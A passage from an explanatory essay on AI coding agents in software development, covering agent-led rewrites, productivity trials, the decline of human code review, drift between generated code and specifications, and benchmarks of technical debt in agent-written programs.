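Even so, Bun's 19 regressions all got past the old tests. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss behaviour hidden in the old system. Someone also has to tell the old program's unwanted bugs apart from oddities that users rely on. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks a team needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens to repeat Bun's success.

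| Case | Specification | Main checks | What people examined | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM | Written specifications | Hidden scenarios, replicas, AI judge | Specifications, scenarios, scores | Demonstrations, no quality figures |
| DocAble | Models and one engineer's aims | Tests, lints, blocking checks | Larger decisions | Size of the codebase, fewer mismatches with models |
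| OpenAI | Prompts and documents | AI reviewers, structural checks, use of the app | Priorities, user feedback, some pull requests | Hundreds of users, estimated tenfold saving in time |
| Bun | The Zig program and a guide | Existing tests, two AI reviewers per change | The guide, agents' output, much of the code | 19 regressions, 128 old bugs fixed |
| GitHub | The TypeScript program | Existing tests, human review | Pull requests, but not every line | 135 releases during the work, faster software |

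The results are most convincing for the rewrites, where the tests came from outside the project. StrongDM's replicas also had an outside standard, because the real Slack and Okta defined what the copies should do. StrongDM's own product had no original to match. Fujitsu's factory encountered the same difference between conversions and new applications.

The savings on rewrites are also easy to overstate. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to do the rewrite by hand, but he added that Bun would never have spent that year. It would have kept fixing memory bugs one by one. Agents made the rewrite possible, which is a real gain, but they did not save Bun a year of three engineers' salaries.

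### The limits of these accounts

Every team chose to publish its own account. Teams whose agents produced an unusable mess had much less reason to write about it, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often the approach works. Most of the writers also have an interest in the result: OpenAI sells Codex, GitHub sells Copilot, Anthropic owns both Claude and Bun, and Davis is promoting a theory he developed from his own project.

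The reports also cover short periods, five months for OpenAI's and about 20 weeks for DocAble's. The worst problems with a codebase often appear after several years, when the people who remember its design have left. Lockwood noticed that two earlier showpieces, Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's web browser, had gone months without any changes. They may have been demonstrations that nobody meant to maintain, but either way they don't show whether agents can maintain what they build.

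The teams disclosed few failures. Sumner disclosed the most, listing regressions and describing false starts. None of the accounts of new products gives a defect rate, whereas Toshiba's factory published its fault rates.

These accounts are good evidence that a few people can now produce and run very large programs without writing the code, which no 4GL or CASE tool allowed. But they give little basis for comparing the lifetime cost of such programs with that of programs developed in the ordinary way.

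### What has returned from the 1970s

These teams most resemble the old factories in their emphasis on method. Lopopolo's team found, as Munson had at SDC, that tools were not enough, and its early progress was slow until it had built up documents, rules and structure around the agents. Like Toshiba's department for checking parts, DocAble's lints turn one person's judgment into a standard for everyone.

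The division of labour has partly returned too. At SDC, some people specified a program and others wrote and tested it. In today's teams, people again supply the specification, while one agent writes the code and another reviews it. SDC's programmers disliked working on a fragment of a system, a problem that doesn't arise with agents.

Reuse has changed the most. Nearly all of Toshiba's later gains came from reusing old code, but OpenAI's team sometimes had Codex write its own version of a public library's functions because that was less work than working around the library. StrongDM released one of its tools as three specification files, with no code, for users to give to their own agents. These teams more often reuse a design, a test suite or a rule than code. SDC likewise reused a design for Morocco's air-defence system.

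None of the new teams has published a test of the arrangement that caused SDC the most trouble, in which a customer elsewhere, such as the Los Angeles police, orders an unfamiliar system and can't yet say what it should do. Sumner had written the original Bun, GitHub was rewriting its own product, and OpenAI's engineers could ask colleagues who used their product every day.

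## Trials and company records of output and review

The teams that let agents write nearly all their code had nothing to compare their results with, because nobody built the same product by hand. Researchers can make such a comparison in a randomised trial by choosing at random who uses AI or which tasks people use it for. Company records cover far more people doing ordinary work, but those programmers chose when to start using AI.

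### Trials with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, when agents were much weaker. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools. According to the summary quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

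Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) mentions possible reasons for the slowdown, including that the developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time cleaning up its code. They also worked interactively with a limited agent instead of leaving it to finish tasks alone, so the result is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. It is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of their speed, and most of the early evidence on CASE tools consisted of such estimates.

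Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

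METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total by about 20 per cent, from 110 hours to 87.5. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5 per cent.

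METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

Other trials have compared agents with simpler AI tools. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI gave 20 experienced users of GitHub Copilot a set of tasks to do with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands, in random order. Participants completed 60 per cent of tasks correctly with the agent and 25 per cent with Copilot, according to *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*

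In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people understood the code they ended up with. In their trial, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the students' files. The other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code, then had 20 minutes to add features to it with only the chatbot to help.

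The students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they scored much lower on the questions. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Beginners who used the agent handed in games as good as the experts' but understood their own games less well. Good code is therefore no longer much evidence that its author can explain it.

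The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and nobody had told the students that they would need to understand the code. Half the questions tested what they remembered without looking at the code, which a reviewer rarely has to do. Even so, someone who has only prompted an agent may have almost no understanding of the code when asked to check it.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so conditions for a large gain were nearly ideal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

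The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the developers who took up AI early were already far more productive than the rest.

Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before starting to use AI and 28 a month afterwards, or 1.4 times as many. Over the same period, colleagues whose AI use didn't change went from 20 to 22, or 1.1 times as many, perhaps because of a busy season. Dividing 1.4 by 1.1 gives 1.27, so the estimated effect of AI is a 27 per cent increase in pull requests.

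The researchers' preferred model does this for everyone at once:

log(y) = a + m + b × A + c × log(1 + U)

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, a is that developer's usual level, and m is whatever affected all developers that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise. U is the number of lines AI had written for the developer up to the month before. The coefficient b measures the jump when someone starts using AI, and c measures how the gain grows with use.

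The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Output hardly changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. In the model, AI use at April 2026 levels multiplies output by 1.46.

The rest of the increase came in early 2026, at the same time for everyone, whether or not the records showed them using AI. Better models and AI reviewers may have caused some of it, since about a third of the supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request the company labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues therefore place the full effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09.

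The effect could also be lower. The term for accumulated use may partly reflect reverse causation, because productive developers accumulate more AI-written lines. When He and colleagues left that term out and estimated a single average effect, their estimates ranged from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the method, and those from the two strictest methods were not clearly different from zero.

The gain doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests because they know managers are counting them. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. The value of the extra code is harder to judge, because AI often writes more lines than it needs to, and pull requests that fixed bugs increased more than those that added features. Some of those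 bugs may have been in the new AI-written code.

Using AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12 per cent, and the true effect could easily have been zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause of the difference. Unlike 4GLs, agents can work on old code, but at this company they did not clearly speed up that work.

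The figures are lower at Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers in the first four months of 2026. They estimated that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain did not fade over the four months. These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24 per cent is on top of any gain from that. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

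Both companies had much less trouble getting people to use the tools than companies had with CASE. Four fifths of the developers in He and colleagues' main sample used AI at some point. At Microsoft, the best predictor of who would try Copilot CLI was whether colleagues under the same senior manager were already using it. When more than a quarter of them were, an engineer's odds of trying it roughly tripled. Organisational resistance, at least from programmers, appears to be a much smaller obstacle this time.

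### What happened to code review

At the company with the order to double output, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because there were more developers and each one produced more. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. People approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, and that share hardly changed. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests and overtook human review within months of the order.

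The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The table includes that growth by showing counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The 2026 figures are approximate.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
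| With an automated review | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more code and wrote more comments in total, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers evidently had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading, and dealt with the extra load through these silent approvals.

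A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, particularly if an automated reviewer has already pointed out the obvious faults. The records show what reviewers wrote and when, but not how closely they read.

### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence of quality

Less human review doesn't seem to have led to more reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also hardly more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Both figures would probably have risen if code quality had suddenly collapsed, so such a collapse is unlikely.

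Smaller problems could easily have gone unnoticed. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Suppose an agent at the online shop gets the refund for half-shipped orders wrong. Customers have started to rely on the cancellation page, so a programmer will probably correct the refund rule and leave the rest in place. If no customer complains, nobody will correct the rule. Fewer people are also reading the code, so such a fault is less likely to be noticed.

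Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look better. Suppose a company merges 100 pull requests in March and 150 in April, and always reverts 2 per cent of them a month after merging. The two reverts in April are equal to only 1.3 per cent of the pull requests merged that month, although the code is no better.

Revert rates also miss the poor code quality that METR's maintainers objected to. Hardly anyone would revert a change for being verbose, but verbose code could slow every later change a little. Security holes may stay hidden for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and maintainability, and that the company may have attached its AI label mostly to safer changes.

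### From commits to releases

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through six stages, from lines of code to published releases. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers in the same year would have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

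The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using each kind of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone and submit a pull request.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
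| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 25% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

The study's main result, which adds the effects of the three tools together, is that commits rose by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The release figure excludes autonomous agents because they can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145 per cent, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

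The speed-up formula predicts a gap of this kind. If coding takes up 20 per cent of the work, as at SDC, and goes 2.45 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.13 times as fast. Releases increased by more than that, 30 per cent, which would fit the formula if coding were about 39 per cent of the work. Supervised agents also do some testing and design, which may explain the difference. The comparison is loose because the study counted commits and releases, not hours, and a developer might publish smaller releases more often.

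Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A while people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by

G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where θ is how strongly the next stage depends on material from the stage before, and σ is how easily more of that material can make up for a lack of human effort. When σ is one half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/((1 − θ) + θ/A). This is the speed-up formula, with θ in place of f and A in place of s.

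The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With θ = 0.75, the ordinary speed-up formula would let unlimited code quadruple the output of the next stage. Setting σ to 0.25 limits the increase to at most 59 per cent. The researchers call their model highly stylised, and a close fit doesn't prove much when the model has two adjustable values and only five results to match.

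The release figures are also the weakest in the study. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before they took up the tool, so the researchers had to leave them out of the release analysis. The 20 per cent rise for supervised agents is an average across three tools. Releases rose by 29 per cent among users of Claude Code and by about 1 per cent or less among users of the other two. In all the percentages, a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 200. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active.

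App store data show a similar pattern. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than those of earlier months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them. Unlike the function points in Woodward's 4GL data, a count of new apps doesn't measure what they do for their users.

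The gap between commits and releases may narrow. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that the results reflect ways of working designed before AI. Companies could move people from writing code to merging and releasing it, and agents are already taking over more of the later stages.

### What records can establish about cause

Programmers often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, so their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by studying two products that don't write code. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI, were much more active for a few weeks and then returned to normal. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making 23 per cent more commits months later. Docker may help people work faster, but an increase this large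 can appear without any AI. The increase is still well below the 109 per cent for supervised agents.

He and colleagues found no upward trend before developers started using AI, which also suggests that AI caused much of the increase. But such records can't rule out that people changed something else at the same time, such as taking on easier work. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that AI raises the number of pull requests, but much weaker for any exact figure.

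Even an accurate figure for output would overstate the time saved. Epoch AI points out that without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently. If an agent writes a report that would have taken a programmer two days, but that nobody would have asked a programmer to write, the company gains a report without saving two days of work. Bun likewise gained a rewrite without saving the time programmers would have needed to write it.

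According to *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), agents sped up open-source projects only where they were the first AI tool in use. The code became more complex and triggered more automatic warnings whether or not the project had used AI tools before.

Good comparisons of work with and without AI are getting harder to make. Developers in METR's study did not want to work without AI, and only 36 developers at the company in He and colleagues' study were still working without it by the end. Researchers may soon have to compare one agent, or one way of reviewing, with another.

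### Review in AI developers' public repositories

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024, when no AI-written pull requests were detectable, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end of that period, 17 per cent of pull requests contained some trace of AI. The true share is probably much higher, because developers often leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code than in early 2024.

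People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without detected AI, the same share as before. For those with detected AI, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few busy contributors or projects may account for it.

Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation tools to submit at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. The share of these pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 per cent by 2026, partly because the mix of active repositories changed. Among repositories active throughout, the rate was about 40 per cent.

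For every 1,000 lines in reviewed pull requests, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments on AI-assisted code as reviewers had written in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on other code. But there was also far more code. If these rates applied to a contributor whose output had grown by 183 per cent, the total number of comments would have stayed about the same or risen by up to 30 per cent. This rough calculation mixes medians and totals, but the result resembles what happened at He and colleagues' company, where the typical reviewer kept commenting on three pull requests a month. If much of the new code is padding, it may also need fewer comments per line.

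These are public projects, and the same organisations may review their private code differently. Bodkin and colleagues also use the figures to support their own proposal for testing whether developers understand what they approve.

### Has anyone observed a verification bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose much less than commits and inferred that human work in the later stages was the bottleneck, but they did not measure how long anyone spent on review. The company records that He and colleagues used contain more direct evidence because they include waiting times.

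Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, delays peaked at 66 hours and then shortened because more of them skipped careful human review.

After the first human review, AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to merge than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the extra time was probably spent more on waiting or reading than on revising the code. Authors may also have used AI for changes that were harder to review.

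In open-source projects, the extra work seems to have fallen on reviewers differently. *Augmentation with Dilution* (2026) found that review depth rose by 5.3 per cent after agents arrived. Volunteer maintainers have more reason to be careful with code from strangers than a company has with code from its own employees, which it can decide to approve automatically. The increase is small, and it doesn't show whether the maintainers could keep up.

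In at least one company, agents have therefore already produced code faster than people can carefully read it, and Bun's backlog of open pull requests suggests the same.

But a verification bottleneck, as defined here, means that nobody can check the code *adequately*, and automated reviewers might be checking it well enough. These records can't show whether they are. A company could find out by having experienced programmers closely examine a random sample of the changes it merged without human review, much as METR's maintainers examined code that had passed its tests.

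## Studies of changing generated code later

A team that merges code without reading it closely may not notice any harm until it has to change that code. Such changes account for most of the cost of software. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites Barry Boehm's estimate that maintenance makes up around 70 per cent of the total. CASE and model-driven tools often ran into trouble during maintenance because people changed the generated code without changing the model it came from.

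### How a model and its code drift apart

Suppose a CASE tool has generated the online shop's program from an analyst's diagram of an order's states. Drift can then set in like this:

1. Customers who paid with gift cards complain that their refunds went to their bank cards. The diagram has no place for such a rule, so a programmer corrects the generated code by hand.
2. The program is now right, but the diagram no longer describes it.
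3. A month later, the analyst adds a "returned" state to the diagram and wants to generate the program again.
4. If the team runs the generator, it overwrites the gift-card rule. If a programmer adds "returned" by hand instead, the team keeps the rule, but the code moves further from the model.

After a few rounds of hand edits, nobody dares to run the generator, and the diagram is just an out-of-date picture.

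Some toolmakers added protected regions, marked places in the generated code where programmers can write by hand. The generator copies their contents into the next version. This works for additions that the tool's designers expected. It doesn't help if the gift-card rule belongs in the middle of a calculation with no protected region. The handwritten lines also depend on the generated code around them, so they may refer to something that no longer exists if the analyst renames "order" to "purchase".

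Other tools offered two-way synchronisation, which reads the edited code and updates the model. This can work fairly well for structure, since a new data field can become a new line in a box on the diagram. But 20 lines that calculate a refund have no counterpart in a diagram of an order's states. The tool must either leave them out or add so much detail that the diagram is as hard to read as the code.

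A stricter remedy was not to edit the generated code at all. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) gives the example of GeneXus, a platform for business applications. Its users maintained data definitions, business rules and reports, and did not read the COBOL, Java or C# that it generated from them. This prevents drift, but only for programs that the platform's notation can fully describe.

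### Losing the reasons instead of the model

A coding agent can edit any code directly, so the shop no longer needs a diagram that could drift from the code. A written specification can still drift if the team keeps one, unless checks like DocAble's catch the mismatch. Teams probably lose the conversation with the agent more often. The manager may have explained there that gift-card refunds must go back to the card because the accounts won't balance otherwise. If the team discards that conversation, another agent may later remove the rule as a needless complication.

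Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tried to recover this information for 72 coding tasks at a company. An LLM read each conversation and the finished code, then wrote a specification in plain English. A second agent, which saw neither the conversation nor the code, rebuilt the change from the specification alone. Other agents scored the result out of 6:

score = 3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of required behaviours present) + 1 if the whole change matches the intent

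The rebuilt versions averaged 5.06, or 5.74 after the LLM revised the weaker specifications. In one example, a developer had changed a program that deletes leftover records. A rebuild from the recovered specification scored 6, but one from the developer's summary scored 0.5. The summary left out details such as the difference between failing to read a record and failing to delete it.

On average, the specifications were also less than a fifth as long as the code changes, so people could review them more quickly. However, Paltenghi and Chandra treated whatever the developer had accepted as what the developer wanted. If an agent misread the rule for half-shipped orders and the manager didn't notice, the mistake would become an official requirement.

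### Keeping the specification and regenerating the code

Di Santi proposes that people maintain only the specification and that agents regenerate the code whenever the specification changes. The specification would have five parts: requirements, rules that must always hold, interfaces, tests, and goals such as speed. This is close to Balzer's programme from the 1980s, except that much of the specification can be ordinary prose and the agent doesn't have to record how it derived the code.

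To test the idea, Di Santi had GPT-5.6 Luna write 20 programs, each without drawing on the others, in LLVM IR, a language close to machine code that few people would want to read. Ten implemented a specification for calculating prices, and ten implemented a specification for deciding who could access a system. All 20 passed every test case, 1,013 for each pricing program and 1,020 for each access program.

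Ten successes don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. A model that got one program in four wrong would still produce ten correct ones in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The specifications were also unusually precise. The pricing one stated the tax rates, the discount thresholds and which way to round half a cent. More importantly, Di Santi never regenerated a program from a changed specification, so the experiment did not test maintenance.

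Stored data makes maintenance harder. If a new version of the shop's program records cancelled orders in a different format, it may not be able to read last year's orders. Di Santi calls this "regeneration amnesia". GeneXus dealt with it by reorganising the database when the model changed. An agent would similarly have to write a program to convert the old data.

Old code can also contain lessons that nobody wrote down. In *Disposable Implementations*, Treude (2026) imagines a payment service with a safeguard that programmers added after a failure but never documented or tested. An agent rewriting the service from its documentation would leave the safeguard out, and the new version would still pass every test.

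Treude describes a small test of regeneration by Bartz-Beielstein, who deleted a 239-line part of a forecasting program and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. All three versions passed the 37 checks. But the documents and checks that the rebuilds relied on came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the deleted code. Keeping them up to date could easily take more work than maintaining the code.

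### When the same text gives different programs

Regenerating a program can also change things nobody asked to change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a model attempted 980 web-development tasks twice with its randomness setting at zero. Even so, 113 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

Better models reduce this problem, at least for behaviour that tests cover. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 42 out of 42 across seven attempts at one task. Opus 4.7, at an effort setting called xHigh, scored 42 in all six attempts, but its programs still differed, with from 174 to 468 lines of visual styling code.

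Some of the differences will matter to users. The shop's accountants may have a spreadsheet that relies on refunds appearing in date order, which the specification never mentions. If people rely on 20 such details, and each has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a regeneration, all 20 would survive only about 36 per cent of the time. An ordinary edit is less risky because it leaves most of the program unchanged.

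*Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) suggests giving the agent the existing code and the change to the specification, so that it updates only the affected part. This is sensible, but it means maintaining the code again.

For now, regenerating code looks practical for small parts with precise specifications and no stored data. In most other cases, editing the existing code is probably safer, so it matters how easily people and agents can change code that AI helped to write.

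### Developers who inherited code written with AI

The best experiment on this question dates from late 2024, before agents were common. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, nearly all professional programmers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a Java web application with AI and others without it. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI.

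Developers who inherited code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without it. Neither this difference (p = 0.56) nor the difference in code quality was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the time difference runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-written code to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment could have missed a slowdown of about a fifth. It had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

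In the first phase, Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who already liked using it, rather than assigning it at random. That group had slightly more Java beginners, which may have made the AI-assisted code look worse. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If hard-to-change code made more people give up, the results would understate how hard that code was to change.

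The first group mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI assistance did not make code much harder for the next person to change, but weak evidence about code that nobody has read.

### What happens to agents' code after merging

Records of open-source projects cover agents, though they show cause less well than experiments do. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written lines. The estimated rate for agents' lines was 1.11 times the rate for human lines, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45.

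The reasons for changing agents' code and human code differed. Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49 per cent higher rate than human lines (interval 5 to 112 per cent). Within 180 days, they had changed 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of human lines. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code. Agents' code also triggered serious security warnings at a 51 per cent higher rate per line than human code.

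Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review went with about 6 per cent more changes to agents' lines, relative to human ones. Projects that review less may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that review prevented the extra changes.

Rahman and colleagues show how much such results can depend on the method of analysis. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. When they counted every line equally and excluded third-party code that people had copied into the projects, later commits changed 23 per cent of agents' lines and 30 per cent of humans' lines. When they included the copied code, the human figure rose to 50 per cent, because a project often replaces such code all at once.

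In most of Rahman and colleagues' analyses, code from agents working under human supervision lasted longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when they allowed for single commits that change thousands of lines. Rahman and colleagues also found that the result on corrections depends on how researchers identify bug fixes.

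Survival is an ambiguous sign of quality. A line may last for years because it is good, because nobody uses the feature it belongs to, or because developers are afraid to change it. These records make it unlikely that agents' code is generally disposable, and they suggest, less firmly, that it needs more repairs.

### Agents that build on their own code

Two benchmarks from 2026 test more directly whether agents create technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models build programs and then extend them, over 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the program began as a search tool for Python files and later had to support five more languages. An agent that had designed its code only for Python would have to redo much of it.

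No model got through every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of stages. Each stage repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 per cent of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that lies in overcomplicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

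weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the weight of all functions with more than 10 paths, divided by the total weight. Suppose the shop's program has a refund function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 200, and ten small functions that weigh 20 each. Erosion is then 200/400, or 50 per cent. If an agent adds more special cases until the refund function has 30 paths and 144 lines, its weight rises to 360 and erosion rises to 64 per cent.

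Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and in 53 per cent of 473 human projects. It averaged 68 per cent in the agents' code and 34 per cent in the human projects. The comparison is rough, because each stage of an agent's run added a major feature, while a human commit may change only a few lines. When asked for cleaner code, GPT-5.5 averaged 21 per cent erosion, below the human average, but it passed fewer stages. Across models, such prompts did little to slow the decline.

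Complicated code is a problem only if it makes later work harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

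| Starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Success here means that the new feature works and everything from the earlier changes still works. Counting only whether the new feature works, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code.

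The damage came from features that were already broken or missing. When an agent's earlier work passed its tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. This is encouraging, because a broken feature is easier to detect than a bad design. The agents never saw the tests, but an ordinary team would run its old tests after every change and should catch many of these failures.

The result may not hold over longer periods. The changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and a sequence of three leaves little time for technical debt to build up. Agents were also more likely to pass the earlier tests on easy projects, where a poor design may do less harm.

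### Programs as theories

In 1985, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason to expect trouble when changing code later. He argued that a program is above all a theory held by the people who built it. They know how each part relates to the real world, why it is the way it is, and where a new requirement would fit. Naur thought code and documents could never fully convey this knowledge. In his main example, a team extending another group's compiler had the full code, the documentation and advice from its builders, but still proposed patches that undermined the compiler's design. The builders quickly saw simpler solutions.

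If Naur was right, nobody holds the theory of a program that an agent wrote and no person studied. Treude quotes the software consultant Piccoli, who says such software "becomes legacy immediately upon creation". Treude and colleagues mention Storey's terms for the loss, "cognitive debt" and "intent debt". The trial with computer science students supports part of this, because the students who used an agent understood their own games less well.

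Other results count against the strongest version of Naur's view. Borg and colleagues' participants typically needed two to three hours to extend a stranger's program. Pan and colleagues' agents started each task with no memory of the previous one, yet they did well whenever the code they inherited worked. For small changes, people and agents can evidently work out enough of a program's theory from its code.

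But the changes Naur's second team made could also work, and they still spoiled the design. *SlopCodeBench* has examples of the same problem. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of writing one shared function.

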